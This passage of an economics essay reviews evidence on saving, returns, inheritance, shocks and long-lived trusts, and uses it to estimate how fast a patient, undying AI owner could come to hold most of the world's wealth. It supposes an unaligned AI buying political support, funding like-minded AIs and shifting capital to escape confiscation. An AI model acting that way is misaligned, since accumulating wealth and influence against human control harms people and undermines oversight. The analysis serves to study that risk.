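The effect is modest, however. Six percentiles is the difference between ranking 47th and 53rd out of a hundred, whereas under the Ramsey conjecture the most patient people end up with everything. These Danes had been adults for only about 20 years, so the experiment can't show where the process would end. It also can't identify the most patient people, who matter most in the theory, because 19% of participants waited every time. The choices imply average discount rates of 39% to 51% a year, at which hardly anyone would save for old age. The experiment is therefore useful for ranking people by patience, but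 its discount rates can't be used for ρ in the models.

### Do the rich save more?

*Do the Rich Save More?* (Dynan, Skinner and Zeldes, 2004) examines saving by working-age American households surveyed in both 1983 and 1989. The fifth with the lowest incomes typically saved 1% of their income, the top fifth saved 24%, and the top 1% saved about half.

Some of those households may have saved more only because they were having a good year. So Dynan and colleagues also ranked households by signs of lasting income, such as the value of their cars, and found much the same pattern. Patience alone didn't explain it. If rich people saved more only because they were more patient, they would also draw down more of their savings in retirement, but Dynan and colleagues found no sign of that in the surveys. They found more support for other motives, such as leaving money to children and preparing for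 medical bills late in life. They also noted that poor households can lose public benefits if they save.

In Norway, richer households save a much larger share of their income only if saving includes capital gains, which are increases in the price of assets people already own. *Saving Behavior Across the Wealth Distribution* (Fagereng, Holm and colleagues, 2019) used government records from 2005 to 2015, which cover nearly everything households own because Norway taxes wealth. Without capital gains, households with positive wealth saved about 7% of their income almost regardless of how rich they were. With capital gains included, the saving rate rose from about zero for households with no wealth to 35% for the richest 1%.

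Suppose two people each earn $100,000 a year and put aside a tenth of it. One has no assets, and the other has assets worth $1 million that rise in price by 2%. If we count the price gain as both income and saving, the asset owner has saved $30,000 out of $120,000, or 25%, even though both people spend $90,000. Fagereng and colleagues call this "saving by holding". The owner only has to keep the assets, which takes no unusual patience or planning.

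Capital gains have to count as saving when we compare shares of wealth. An owner who keeps stock that has risen by $100 gains as much wealth as one who reinvests a $100 dividend. Van Langenhove (2025), in *Saving Rate Heterogeneity across the Wealth Distribution in the United States*, found that capital gains accounted for over 80% of saving by the richest tenth of Americans.

*Do the Rich Really Save More?*, a 2025 paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, gives ordinary saving a somewhat larger role. It compares Americans' wealth in 2022 with their lifetime earnings. Only the top tenth or fifth of earners had unusually high wealth for their earnings, and the top tenth still did even without capital gains.

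Saving a large part of income doesn't guarantee a growing share of wealth, because a group's share grows only if its wealth grows faster than everyone else's. Van Langenhove found that from 2001 to 2021, the wealth of the richest tenth of Americans grew about as fast as that of people in the middle, or somewhat faster. He also cites figures for Sweden from 2000 to 2007, when people in the middle increased their wealth by 11.4% a year and the richest tenth by less than 7.4%. People in the middle can keep up mainly because what they save from wages is large relative to their wealth. Someone with $100,000 who saves $7,000 from their pay adds 7% to their wealth, but the same saving adds only 0.07% to a fortune of $10 million.

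These comparisons overstate how well the middle does. Van Langenhove groups households by the wealth they end up with, so his middle groups include many who have just risen from below. These moves account for all the growth he measures in parts of the middle, but less than a third of the growth at the top.

Norwegian data also give a rough idea of how much of their wealth the very rich spend. *Why Are the Wealthiest So Wealthy?* (Hubmer et al., 2026) followed households from 1993 to 2019. On average, the richest 0.1% of people aged 50 to 54 had increased their wealth over 26 years from about 7 times the national average to 124 times, and had saved around 80% of their income, counting capital gains as income. These numbers imply that they spent about $500,000 a year, or 2% to 3% of their wealth. If humanity spent at those rates, the thrifty AI of the earlier examples would go from 1% of all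 wealth to half in roughly 150 to 230 years.

### Do the rich earn higher returns?

*Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth* (Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues, 2019), another study of the Norwegian records, found that people at the 90th percentile of wealth earned annual returns 18 percentage points higher than people at the 10th, or 10 points higher after tax. Much of the gap comes from debt, since people near the bottom owe more than they own and pay interest on the debt. On financial assets alone, such as bank deposits and shares, the gap was only 1.6 points.

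The pattern is similar in the United States, where Xavier found that average returns rise from 3.6% a year at the 20th percentile of wealth to 8.3% at the 99th. According to *Top Wealth in America*, the richest Americans also earn about three times the average interest rate on bonds, deposits and loans, partly because they lend to riskier borrowers.

Economists disagree about how much of the difference is a reward for risk. Bach, Calvet and Sodini studied Swedish records in *Rich Pickings* and concluded that the rich earn more largely because they take more risk. The Norwegian researchers think risk explains only part of the difference. Some Norwegians persistently earned more than others even on insured bank deposits, which carried no risk. Knowledge and business talent probably matter too, and they are only partly inherited. The children of people with very high returns tended to earn returns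 closer to the average.

Large fortunes also justify more effort in investing. *Capital Management and Wealth Inequality* (Best and Dogra, 2023) gives the example of an investor who can earn an extra five percentage points a year by studying investments full time. That is worth $50 million a year to someone with $1 billion, but only $500 to someone with $10,000, who would do better to take a job. In the paper's model, people differ only in starting wealth, and a small minority of full-time investors ends up owning all the capital.

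In the model, giving everybody cheap, good advice makes ownership more concentrated, not less. If full-time study adds only half a percentage point to returns, an investor needs a far larger fortune to make it worthwhile, so fewer and richer people do it. This result depends on investors having to do the work themselves, so it would not hold if everybody had equally good AI advisers.

Piketty's best-known evidence that larger fortunes earn higher returns comes from American university endowments. From 1980 to 2010, endowments of less than $100 million earned about 6% a year after inflation and costs, while those of Harvard, Yale and Princeton earned about 10%. As Trammell and Patel explain, Piketty thought the largest funds could hire better managers and had access to more kinds of investments. The advantage may not have lasted, since Richard Ennis, a former investment consultant, found that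 large endowments did worse than comparable index portfolios in the decade or so after the 2008 financial crisis.

Rich investors can also buy into young companies before the public can. Trammell and Patel report that private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and now hold 19%. Gocmen, Martínez-Toledano and Mittal (2026), in *Private Capital Markets and Inequality*, estimate that rich investors' extra returns on early-stage companies explain 26% of the growth in the wealth share of the richest 0.5% of Americans from 2010 to 2022. In the model from *Private Innovation and Wealth Inequality*, exclusive access to profits from private firms' innovations accounts for half to two-thirds of the rise in the top 1%'s share since 1979. Both estimates compare the actual economy with a simulated one, so they depend on how well the researchers modelled what would have happened otherwise.

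### Piketty's comparison of return and growth

Piketty argued that wealth tends to concentrate when the return on capital (r) is higher than the economy's growth rate (g). If capital returns 5% and the economy grows by 1%, an owner's wealth will grow as fast as the economy if they reinvest a fifth of the return, and faster if they reinvest more.

The return on wealth has been higher than economic growth for most of modern history. In *The Rate of Return on Everything* (2019), Òscar Jordà and colleagues collected returns on shares, housing, bonds and short-term government debt in 16 rich countries from 1870 to 2015. Shares and housing each returned about 7% a year on average after inflation, and government bonds about 2.5%. Combined, these assets returned about 6% a year, while the economies grew by about 3%. Growth exceeded the return only in the decades of the two world wars.

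Someone who bought shares and held them would have earned less than the average suggests, because volatility reduced the compound return to under 5%. Returns also varied widely by country. American shares returned 6.6% a year after inflation from 1900 to 2024, and shares in the rest of the world 4.3%, according to the 2025 UBS yearbook by Elroy Dimson, Paul Marsh and Mike Staunton. At those rates, with all dividends reinvested and before tax, an American portfolio grew roughly 3,000-fold and a portfolio from the rest of the world about 190-fold.

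A return above the growth rate doesn't by itself make wealth more concentrated. With a 6% return and 3% growth, owners who spend 3% of their wealth each year only keep pace with the economy, and if they also pay taxes they fall behind. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson found no clear sign in data from many countries that the income share of the top 1% rose when the gap between returns and growth was wider. Piketty replied that he didn't consider this gap the main cause of recent changes in inequality. He thinks it amplifies other causes over long periods, an effect that a comparison over a few decades could easily miss.

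Trammell and Patel, who think Piketty was wrong about the past, also dispute his evidence that capital owners' share of income rises as they accumulate more. Piketty pointed out that Britain and France had unusually little capital in the middle of the twentieth century, and that capital's share of income was low then too. The economist Matthew Rognlie found that this pattern reverses if one leaves out housing and accounts properly for wear and tear and for changes in the price of capital goods. This objection does not address who comes to own the capital.

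### How long do fortunes last?

Guglielmo Barone and Sauro Mocetti matched surnames in Florence's tax records from 1427 and 2011. They estimated that people whose surname ranked near the top in 1427 were a little over 10% wealthier in 2011 than people whose surname ranked near the bottom. If rich families had kept reinvesting, old wealth would now dominate. One florin invested in 1427 at 3% after inflation, with nothing spent or taxed, would have become more than 30 million florins by 2011.

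Remarkably, some difference remains after almost six centuries, but it is a tiny fraction of the original one. Surnames are also an imperfect guide to ancestry, and the comparison omits families that left Florence or died out.

Gregory Clark and Neil Cummins traced English families with rare surnames through records of wealth at death from 1858 to 2012. They estimated that about 70% to 75% of a family's advantage or disadvantage in wealth passed to each new generation. Economists usually find much less persistence when they compare only parents and children. Still, at that rate only about a fifth of the advantage would remain after five generations. A family would have to pass on more than 100% of its advantage to keep pulling ahead.

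The very top of the wealth distribution changes faster. *Forbes* magazine published its first list of the 400 richest Americans in 1982, and Robert Arnott, William Bernstein and Lillian Wu found only 34 of those people on the 2014 list. Some had died and left their money to several heirs, and others had grown richer too slowly to stay on the list. The smallest fortune on the list rose from $75 million to $1.55 billion, or almost 10% a year. American shares returned more than 11% a year over the same period. So before tax, even the poorest member of the original 400 could have stayed on it by holding ordinary shares and spending 1% of their wealth a year.

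*The Missing Billionaires* (2023), by Victor Haghani and James White, makes a similar calculation. There were about 4,000 millionaires in the United States in 1900. Suppose a quarter of them had $5 million, invested it in American shares, spent 2% a year, paid their taxes and had an average number of children. They would now have about 16,000 billionaire descendants. In 2022 the country had only around 700 billionaires, and hardly any of them owed their wealth to a fortune from 1900.

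Haghani and White mostly blame families for taking the wrong amount of risk and spending too much. But they assume the returns of a stock market that turned out to be one of the best in the world. If a family had earned the 4.3% that shares returned elsewhere and spent 2%, it would have had 2.3% left before taxes and division among heirs, and few of its descendants would be billionaires.

New fortunes also tend to grow faster than old ones. Hubmer and colleagues split the richest 0.1% of Norwegians in their early fifties into four equal groups by how much wealth they had started with or inherited. In their early twenties, the top group ("Old Money") already had 26 times the national average wealth, while the bottom group ("New Money") had slightly more debts than assets. Over the next 26 years, the New Money group earned 12.2% a year on their wealth and the Old Money group 7.5%. The New Money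 group also saved about 20 percentage points more of their income. The Old Money group was still richer at the end and had pulled further ahead of the rest of the country.

The same researchers estimated why the top 0.1% of people aged 45 to 64 were so much richer than typical households. Higher saving rates accounted for 36% of the gap, inheritances for 31%, higher returns for 28% and higher pay for only 5%. This accounting assumes that people would have behaved the same way without one of these advantages. The results support the theory's emphasis on saving, but they cover only part of one lifetime, before most of these owners had to pass their wealth on.

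### What would hold back an owner that never dies?

In *Yes, r > g. So What?* (2015), the economist Greg Mankiw estimated how quickly a family fortune normally shrinks. He assumed that heirs spend about 3% of their wealth a year, that the number of heirs grows by about 2% a year, and that taxes take another 2%. An heir's wealth would keep up with the economy only if the return on capital exceeded the economy's growth rate by seven percentage points. In the records Jordà and colleagues collected, the difference was about three points.

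The table applies these numbers to an heir and to a single AI that reinvests everything and pays the same taxes.

| Yearly effect on wealth relative to the economy | Heir of a rich family | AI owner |
|---|---|---|
| Return above economic growth | +3% | +3% |
| Spending | −3% | 0 |
| Division among heirs | −2% | 0 |
| Taxes | −2% | −2% |
| Total | −4% | +1% |

The heir's share of the economy halves about every 17 years, while the AI's doubles about every 70 years. Family fortunes can therefore disperse in an economy where an AI's fortune would keep growing. With its share growing 1% a year, the AI would still need almost four centuries to go from 1% of all wealth to half, even if its return stayed three points above growth throughout.

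Inheritance spreads wealth among people who have less of it. *The Role of Bequests in Shaping Wealth Inequality* (Boserup, Kopczuk and Kreiner) compares Danes aged 45 to 50 who had just lost a parent with others of the same age whose parents had not died. One to three years after the death, inheritances made up 26% of the heirs' average wealth. These inheritances widened the gaps between heirs in kroner but reduced the share of wealth held by the richest, because an inheritance adds proportionally more to a small fortune. An AI that never died would not have its wealth spread among heirs.

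**Taxes.** An AI would also have to pay taxes, but many taxes fall due only when owners die or sell. An estate tax of 40%, the top federal rate in the United States, costs a family that pays it once every 35 years about 1.5% of its wealth a year. An owner that never died would never pay it. Capital gains taxes are usually due only on a sale, so owners can put them off. This is why Americans pay an effective rate of only about 5% on their capital gains, as estimated by Campbell, Robbins and Wylde (2025) in *The distribution of capital gains in the United States*, although the economist David Splinter has raised concerns about their work. An AI that didn't need to sell assets to pay for consumption could put off this tax for centuries. An annual tax on wealth, such as Norway's tax of around 1%, would slow the growth of the AI's wealth, as spending would.

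**Bad investments.** An AI could lose everything on bad investments, just as a person could, and it would have more time in which to do so. If it had a one-in-five chance of losing everything each century, it would have only about a one-in-three chance of lasting five centuries. Spreading its money widely would reduce this risk, but it would also mean giving up the kind of investment that makes people very rich. The richest Norwegians had about 90% of their wealth in shares, almost all of it in private businesses, and the self-made among them earned 18% a year on those holdings.

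An AI could copy its skills exactly, so it could avoid the human problem of talented investors having less talented children. But it would still run out of small, highly profitable businesses to buy. In Norway, long-run returns on business wealth and shares were above 16% a year for much of the richest tenth, but only 11% for the richest 0.1%. Hubmer and colleagues explain this by assuming that even a talented entrepreneur earns less on each extra dollar as a business grows. As an AI's fortune became a large part of the economy, its return would have to approach the average return on all capital. It would then have no advantage in returns, but it could still increase its share of wealth by spending less.

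**Gifts.** Many of the richest people choose to break up their fortunes by giving money away. The investor Warren Buffett, for example, has promised to give away more than 99% of his. An unaligned AI would give money away only if this served its goals, for instance by buying political support or funding another AI with the same goals. Such gifts could reduce the AI's wealth but not its influence.

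Neither Mankiw's estimate nor the table includes wars, revolutions or sudden inflation, which have destroyed many fortunes and could destroy an AI's too.

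## What has destroyed accumulated fortunes in the past?

Apart from spending and division among heirs, the main causes of the loss of large fortunes have been war, revolution, taxation and inflation. These often occurred together between 1914 and 1950, when the richest families in Russia lost everything and those in Japan lost more than nine-tenths of their wealth. Losses that large could set back even an owner that never died or spent anything. But they would change the human share of wealth only if people and AIs lost different fractions of what they owned.

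### War and revolution

Japan's largest 1% of estates had lost 90% of their 1936 real value by 1945 and almost 97% by 1949, according to the Adam Smith Institute's *Violence is History's Great Leveller*. The largest 0.01% shrank by a factor of about 140.

Bombing and government policy both shrank Japanese fortunes in the Second World War and its aftermath. The war destroyed about a quarter of Japan's physical assets, largely in the air raids of 1945, but the incomes of the rich had been falling since 1938. To pay for the war and keep farms and factories producing, the government capped dividends, held down rents and raised taxes six times between 1937 and 1945. After the surrender, the American occupation forced landlords to sell their land to tenants and broke up the zaibatsu, the conglomerates that a few rich families controlled.

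In Europe, too, most of the loss came from low saving and falling asset prices, including losses on foreign investments. Physical destruction explains the rest, about a quarter of the fall in French and German wealth relative to national income between 1910 and 1950, and only about 4% of the fall in Britain. In *Global Wealth Accumulation and Ownership Patterns, 1800-2025*, Bauluz, Brassac and colleagues (2025) estimate that the world's capital was worth about five years of net output in 1910 and three in 1950. It is now worth more than six, so the world has rebuilt what it lost, though the new wealth often belongs to different owners.

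Revolutions left some owners with nothing to rebuild from. The Bolsheviks abolished private ownership of land in 1917, repudiated the Russian state's debts early in 1918 and then nationalised large industry. Foreigners lost their money too, including many French savers who had bought Russian bonds. In the 1990s Russia paid France $400 million to settle their claims, a small fraction of what they had lent. Investors in China lost their holdings after the Communist victory of 1949. By 1950 about one person in three lived under a communist government, according to VoxEU's *Inequality*.

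Investors could protect most of their wealth from these revolutions by owning assets in several countries. Russia made up roughly 6% of the world's stock market by value in 1900, so someone who held shares in every market in proportion to its size lost about 6% of their wealth in 1917, while a Russian who owned only Russian shares lost all of it.

### Taxes and inflation

Governments also took wealth by law. From 1946, Japan's property tax applied to about 13% of households and took a third of their property on average. The richest 5,000 households lost more than 70%.

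In 1952 West Germany imposed a levy of half the value of the assets that people had owned in mid-1948, partly to compensate refugees and families who had lost their homes in the bombing. Owners had 30 years to pay. Before interest, the yearly instalments came to less than 2% of the assets' original value. Most owners could pay them out of income, and their assets grew quickly in the meantime.

Taxes can also stop a fortune from growing back. VoxEU reports that across 20 countries, top tax rates in the early 1940s averaged about a third on estates and almost two-thirds on income, and often stayed near wartime levels until the 1970s. Japan's top estate tax rate exceeded 70% from 1950. Adjusted for inflation, its very largest estates were smaller in 2002 than in 1936, although output per person had risen about tenfold.

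Inflation destroys only claims to a fixed sum of money, such as bonds and bank deposits. In 1914 a dollar cost 4.2 German marks, and in November 1923 it cost 4.2 trillion. The government introduced a new mark worth a trillion old ones, so a family with 100,000 marks in war bonds had a ten-millionth of a new mark. People who had borrowed to buy farms or factories kept the property, and their debts disappeared. A law of 1925 restored about a quarter of the original value of most mortgages but gave most holders of government bonds much less.

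Prices in Japan rose by 5,300% between 1944 and 1948, so cash lost about 98% of its value. The landlords who had to sell their land received compensation in fixed sums of yen, which also lost most of its value to inflation.

Slower inflation can do nearly as much harm if it lasts. The economists Carmen Reinhart and M. Belen Sbrancia found that interest rates in rich countries were below inflation about half the time between 1945 and 1980, while governments kept rates low and limited what else savers could buy. A bond that loses 3% of its real value each year loses 60% in 30 years.

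### Did violence do most of the levelling?

The historian Walter Scheidel, in *The Great Leveler* (2017), argues that for thousands of years only four kinds of violent shock have greatly reduced inequality: wars that mobilise whole populations, revolutions, the collapse of states, and plagues. His strongest modern evidence comes from the world wars. In seven countries affected by them, the share of wealth held by the richest 1% fell by about a third on average between 1914 and 1945. He also attributes the taxes, trade unions and welfare states that kept inequality low afterwards largely to the wars.

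Waldenström (2021), in *Wealth and History*, argues that the wars played a smaller part. He finds that the richest 1% owned between 50% and 70% of all wealth in Western countries around 1910 and between 20% and 30% in the 1970s, and that wealth followed similar trends in countries that stayed out of both wars, such as Sweden. He attributes this fall mainly to ordinary households acquiring homes and pension savings. He also cites newer estimates that put European wealth before 1914 at about five years of national income, rather than Piketty's six to eight, so there was less for the wars to destroy.

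The rich can lose share this way without losing any money. If they own 60 units of wealth and everyone else owns 40, a sixfold rise in everyone else's wealth cuts the share of the rich from 60% to 20%. Iacono (2018), in *Book Review*, hopes that scholars will pay more attention to peaceful levelling.

Waldenström's explanation fits the long decline better than the sudden ones. Home ownership can't explain how Japan's largest fortunes collapsed within 13 years, and Waldenström allows that the wars may have had lasting effects in France and Germany. But peaceful levelling worked because households could buy homes and pensions out of their wages. If full automation removed most wages, people could not catch up with AI owners this way, and narrowing the gap would depend more on shocks or deliberate policy.

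### What surviving markets leave out

Investors usually estimate long-run returns from markets that still exist, which makes investing look safer and more profitable than it was. This is called survivor bias.

Suppose every market either doubles or halves each decade, with equal chances, and closes for good if it falls to a quarter of its starting value. After two decades, out of every four markets, one has quadrupled, two are back where they started and one has closed. The compound growth rate, averaged across all four, is zero. A historian who has records only for the three survivors will find average growth of 2.3% a year.

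William Goetzmann, an economist at Yale, describes a more general model of this kind in NBER's *Stock Markets, Behavior, and the Limits of History*. In the model, the higher the level at which markets drop out of the record, the more the survivors overstate the return investors could have expected. Goetzmann and Philippe Jorion therefore set out to collect data on markets that had failed or shut down as well as successful ones.

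*Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century* (Jorion and Goetzmann, 1999) covers 39 countries from 1921 to 1996. After inflation, American share prices rose by 4.3% a year, more than in any other country, while the median for the others was 0.8%. At those rates, American prices rose more than 23-fold over 75 years, while prices in the median country less than doubled. These figures leave out dividends, so total returns were higher everywhere. An earlier draft, NBER's *A Century of Global Stock Markets*, put the median at 1.5%, so the exact gap depends on how one treats incomplete records. American prices were about as volatile as those elsewhere, which suggests that Americans did not earn more simply by accepting larger swings.

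Nobody in 1900 could have been sure that the United States would do best. It had 15% of the world's stock market by value, compared with 13% for Germany and 11.5% for France, according to Morningstar (2020). By 2020 the American share was 54.5%.

Later work covering a longer period found the same danger. Aizhan Anarkulova, Scott Cederburg and Michael O'Doherty simulated 30-year investments using records from 39 developed countries between 1841 and 2019. According to Steve LeCompte's summary, investors had a 12.1% chance of ending with less than they began with, after inflation, compared with close to zero using American data alone. The final value of a dollar was similar, at $7.34 in the broad sample and $8.03 in the American one, so relying on the American record mainly understates the risk of a very bad outcome.

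Survivor bias doesn't by itself favour people or AIs, because if both hold the same investments, a lower return slows both fortunes equally. But a lower return makes it riskier for people to rely on spending a fixed amount each year, since an amount that barely reduces their share of wealth at a high return can use up all their income at a lower one.

### How families recovered

Some families regained their position after losing most of what they had. *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (Ager, Boustan and Eriksson, 2019) studies white Southerners after the American Civil War, which ended slavery. Before the war, slaveholders counted the people they enslaved as property, and these people made up about half of the region's recorded wealth. Almost no slaveholder received compensation when the people they had enslaved became free. Between 1860 and 1870, the wealth of white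 Southern households fell by 38% at the median and by 75% at the 90th percentile.

Ager and colleagues (2021) used census records to compare households that were equally rich in 1860 but held different amounts of their wealth in slaves. Those with more slaves lost more by 1870, but their sons had almost entirely caught up with the sons of the comparison households by 1900, and their grandsons had fully caught up by 1940. The researchers found that marriage and other ties among elite families probably helped, with less evidence that inherited business skill did.

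These families recovered relative to other Southerners, who were living through the same regional decline, but they remained behind Northerners who had been equally rich in 1860. About a quarter of the fathers' losses relative to the North persisted among their sons in 1900, and about a tenth among their grandsons in 1940. Similarly, a human family could regain its place among other people while people as a whole fell behind AIs.

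*Persistence through Revolutions* (2020), by Alberto Alesina and co-authors, found a similar recovery in China. The Communists took land from the old elite in the 1950s, and the Cultural Revolution of 1966 to 1976 disrupted their children's schooling. But almost half a century later, people whose grandparents belonged to the pre-revolutionary elite earned 16% more and had 11% more schooling than others. The researchers found that families had passed on knowledge and attitudes to work, and that ties between relatives had survived.

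With a 16% income advantage, these families had regained some of their status but not their property. They did so by working in an economy that rewarded education and connections. If machines did nearly all the work, people who lost their capital could not recover this way. An AI that lost its capital might, because it could still sell its services as long as it had a computer to run on and was allowed to keep what it earned.

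### What a shock costs per year

To compare rare disasters with spending, we can convert them into a yearly rate. An owner who loses 90% of their wealth once a century keeps a tenth of it. Spread evenly over the century, that is the same as losing about 2.3% every year, since e^(−0.023 × 100) is about 0.1. In general:

yearly cost = −ln(fraction kept) ÷ years between shocks

| Loss | How often | Cost per year |
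|---|---|---|
| 50% | once a century | 0.7% |
| 90% | once a century | 2.3% |
| 97%, as in Japan from 1936 to 1949 | once a century | 3.5% |
| 50% | every 30 years | 2.3% |
| 70%, Japan's top estate tax rate | every 30 years | 4.0% |

Losing half of a fortune every 30 years reduces it about as much over time as losing 90% once a century. A total loss can't be expressed as a yearly rate of loss in this way, because an owner with nothing left cannot recover by saving.

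Losses also depend on how widely a group spreads its wealth. If each owner has a 1% chance each year of losing 90%, a single owner typically loses 2.3% a year over the long run. A large group of owners who face this risk independently loses only 0.9% of its combined wealth each year, because 1% of its members lose 90% of theirs. Human wealth is spread across many countries and governments, so a local disaster would destroy only a small part of it. An AI with all its capital in one country would be much more exposed, unless it spread its investments too or had allies with the same goals elsewhere.

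### Which owner would lose more?

When a shock hits, the odds change as follows:

new odds = old odds × (fraction humans keep ÷ fraction AIs keep)

If humans own 99 units of wealth and AIs own 1, a war that destroys half of each side's wealth leaves them with 49.5 and 0.5, which is still a ratio of 99 to 1. Something close to this happened among French citizens around the Second World War. French wealth collapsed relative to national income, and the income share of the top 1% almost halved, but the concentration of wealth continued on its earlier, gradual course, according to Brassac (2026).

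If AIs alone lost 90% of their wealth, the ratio of human to AI wealth would rise to 990 to 1. If people spent 2% of their wealth a year, the ratio would take 115 years to fall back to 99 to 1, so one such loss every 115 years would cancel the effect of human spending. If people alone lost 90%, the ratio would fall to 9.9 to 1, and the two groups' wealth would be equal in 115 years instead of 230.

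A shock that destroys the same fraction of human and AI wealth can still reduce the human share later. If a family that spends 2% of its wealth a year loses half of that wealth, it must spend 4% of what remains to live as before, while an AI without living costs can keep reinvesting everything. Something like this happened in Britain, where low saving explains almost half of the fall in wealth relative to income between 1910 and 1950.

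In a future war, AIs might lose more than people if armies attacked data centres and power plants, which would probably make up most of AI wealth. Human investors would own many of these too, but people also hold much of their wealth in homes and land, so bombing cities would shift the losses towards people. A plague would kill owners without damaging their machines, and the human share would stay about the same as long as some heirs survived. Inflation would probably hurt people more, since many keep their savings in bank deposits, whereas an AI seeking growth would own productive assets and might even have debts that inflation would make easier to repay.

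As long as people control the government, AIs that own wealth would be easy targets for confiscation, much as foreign investors have often been. Even owners with full political rights have not been safe. In 1946 and 1947, France forced its own citizens to hand over their foreign securities. A levy could single out AI wealth as France's singled out foreign securities.

However, owners can escape many local shocks if they see them coming. Trammell and Patel expect capital to become more mobile under full automation, because robot factories won't need a skilled local workforce. In their example, an investor has equal capital in two countries and sends all new investment to one of them. That country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about a decade at a 5% return, or in less than a year at a 100% return. People care much more about where they live than about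 where their capital is, so they would find it harder to move themselves and their homes out of danger.

Trammell and Patel also suggest that AI could make the world so stable that wars and other shocks no longer break up fortunes. For example, a government with no popular support could use a robot army to put down a revolution. With permanent peace, an AI like the one in the comparison with a rich heir would keep increasing its share of the economy by 1% a year after tax. If it lost 90% of its wealth once a century while the rest of the economy lost nothing, its share would instead shrink by an average of 1.3% a year, halving about every 53 years.

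The same stability would also protect people's property, and that protection is worth more to them if they are more likely than AIs to lose their wealth. If people spent 2% of their wealth a year and also lost 90% once a century while AIs lost nothing, AIs would reach parity after roughly 107 years, compared with 230 years if there were no shocks. Lasting stability would therefore help people most if it kept AIs from seizing their wealth, and hurt them most if people could otherwise have seized the wealth of AIs.

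## Can funds and trusts save for people over centuries?

A fund can save more than its members would choose to if its rules limit withdrawals and are hard for members to change. Some funds have kept their capital for centuries this way. But most pay out too much to keep their share of wealth alongside an owner that spends nothing. The best-known attempts to reinvest nearly everything produced far less than their founders calculated.

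### How a fund can be more patient than its members

Suppose a town owns a $100 million fund that returns 5% a year after inflation, and its residents would like to spend 8% of the fund each year. That would leave about $22 million after 50 years. If a rule limits withdrawals to 3%, the fund instead grows to $269 million, even though the residents are no more patient than before.

Trust law makes limits on spending hard to break. Trustees own the property and manage it for the beneficiaries, and a court can stop either group from spending the capital early. A state can write a limit into its constitution, so an ordinary majority can't remove it. These limits help people like those Wei Dai described, who plan every year to start saving next year.

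The residents can still undo the rule's effect privately. They might borrow against future payouts, or save less of their own money because the fund will support them in old age. The fund would then grow while the town's total wealth did not.

### Franklin's 200-year loans

Benjamin Franklin, who died in 1790, left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia. *Franklin's Will* told the cities to lend the money at 5% to married craftsmen under 25 who had finished an apprenticeship. Borrowers would repay a tenth of the loan each year with interest, and the managers would lend the money out again. Franklin calculated that each fund would hold £131,000 after a century. Each city would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the other £31,000 for another century. He expected that to grow to £4,061,000, which the city and state would then spend.

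His arithmetic was sound, since money that earns 5% grows about 131-fold in a century. His plan also called for a lower rate of spending than almost any modern endowment. Spending 100 parts out of 131 once a century slows a fund's long-run growth only as much as spending 1.4% of the fund each year.

Boston's fund reached about $391,000 after its first century, according to *What “Miracle of Compound Interest”?*. It had grown about 4.6% a year, less than half a percentage point below the rate Franklin assumed, but that difference left it a third smaller than he had forecast. Philadelphia's fund held only $172,350 in 1907, which implies growth of about 3.2% a year. *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue* (Yenawine, 1995) puts the two funds' combined final value at $6.5 million, against a forecast of $36 million.

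The second century went worse than these amounts suggest. If Boston kept back 31 parts in 131, as Franklin had asked, it began the second century with about $93,000. By 1991 this had grown 50-fold to $4.65 million, but prices had risen about fifteenfold, so the fund's purchasing power had only a little more than tripled. The American economy grew about 25-fold after inflation in the same period, so the fund's share of it fell to roughly an eighth of its starting level, even though Franklin's plan was to reinvest everything. American shares returned 6.6% a year after inflation from 1900, and at that rate the fund's purchasing power would have grown several hundredfold.

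Franklin had tied his funds to apprenticeship, a way of training craftsmen that later disappeared. Boston made its last loan to a married apprentice in about 1886, according to the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts in *Franklin Foundation v. Attorney General* (1993). Yenawine blames the managers of both funds for failing to keep lending. Disputes also cost money. Swett's *Guide to the Franklin Fund records* describes how Franklin's heirs sued in 1891 and the city's treasurer then held about $329,000 for years while people argued over who the lawful managers were. That money grew by only about 2% a year before the managers spent it on a technical school in 1907.

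Politicians tried to open Boston's fund early. In 1958 the state legislature voted to give the money to the school, but in 1960 the court refused to end the trust. A 1977 bill would have promised the money to Boston University, but the court advised in 1978 that the bill would be unconstitutional. When the 200 years ended, the court ruled that the city and state should share the money as Franklin had wanted, but the legislature passed a new law giving it to the school. Philadelphia received about $520,000 as its part of the local fund, according to the local news site Billy Penn (2023). The city first planned to spend this on promoting tourism, but after people objected, a panel recommended training young people in trades and applied science.

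So courts were able to protect capital from impatient politicians for two centuries, but they couldn't make anybody invest it well.

### Thellusson's will and the laws it inspired

Peter Thellusson, a London merchant banker, died in 1797 and left about £600,000 in a trust for his descendants. He told his trustees to reinvest all the income in land until the last of the nine sons, grandsons and great-grandsons alive or conceived at his death had died. The fortune would then go to the eldest male descendant of each of his three sons, so nobody living when he died could inherit any of it.

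Lawyers calculated that the trust could reach £19 million in 70 years at 5%, according to a Scottish Law Commission paper on trust law. The last of the nine died in 1856. By then a 5% return should have produced nearly £11 million, but the estate was worth little more than half a million. The property had yielded about £20,000 a year at the start, or 3.3%, and even that rate should have compounded to about £4 million.

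The family and its lawyers spent some 60 years in court and obtained more than 950 orders, at a cost of about £150,000. Legal fees can explain only a small part of the missing millions. The Court of Chancery, which supervised the trust, had let reinvestment almost stop. Lord Brougham, who headed that court, said in 1831 that the estate's yearly income had risen only to about £22,000 in 33 years.

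Members of Parliament feared that such a fortune would endanger the state, and in 1800 they passed the Accumulations Act by 50 votes to 3. After that, a founder could order trustees to reinvest income only for a limited time, such as the founder's own life, 21 years after the founder's death, or the childhood of an heir.

An older English rule, the rule against perpetuities, limits how long a founder can leave it uncertain who will own the property. Under its traditional form, it must be certain that the question will be settled within 21 years of the death of somebody alive when the gift takes effect. The official notes to the *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009* give the example of a gift to the first of A's children to become a doctor. If none of the children is a doctor yet, the gift fails, because the first might qualify more than 21 years after A dies.

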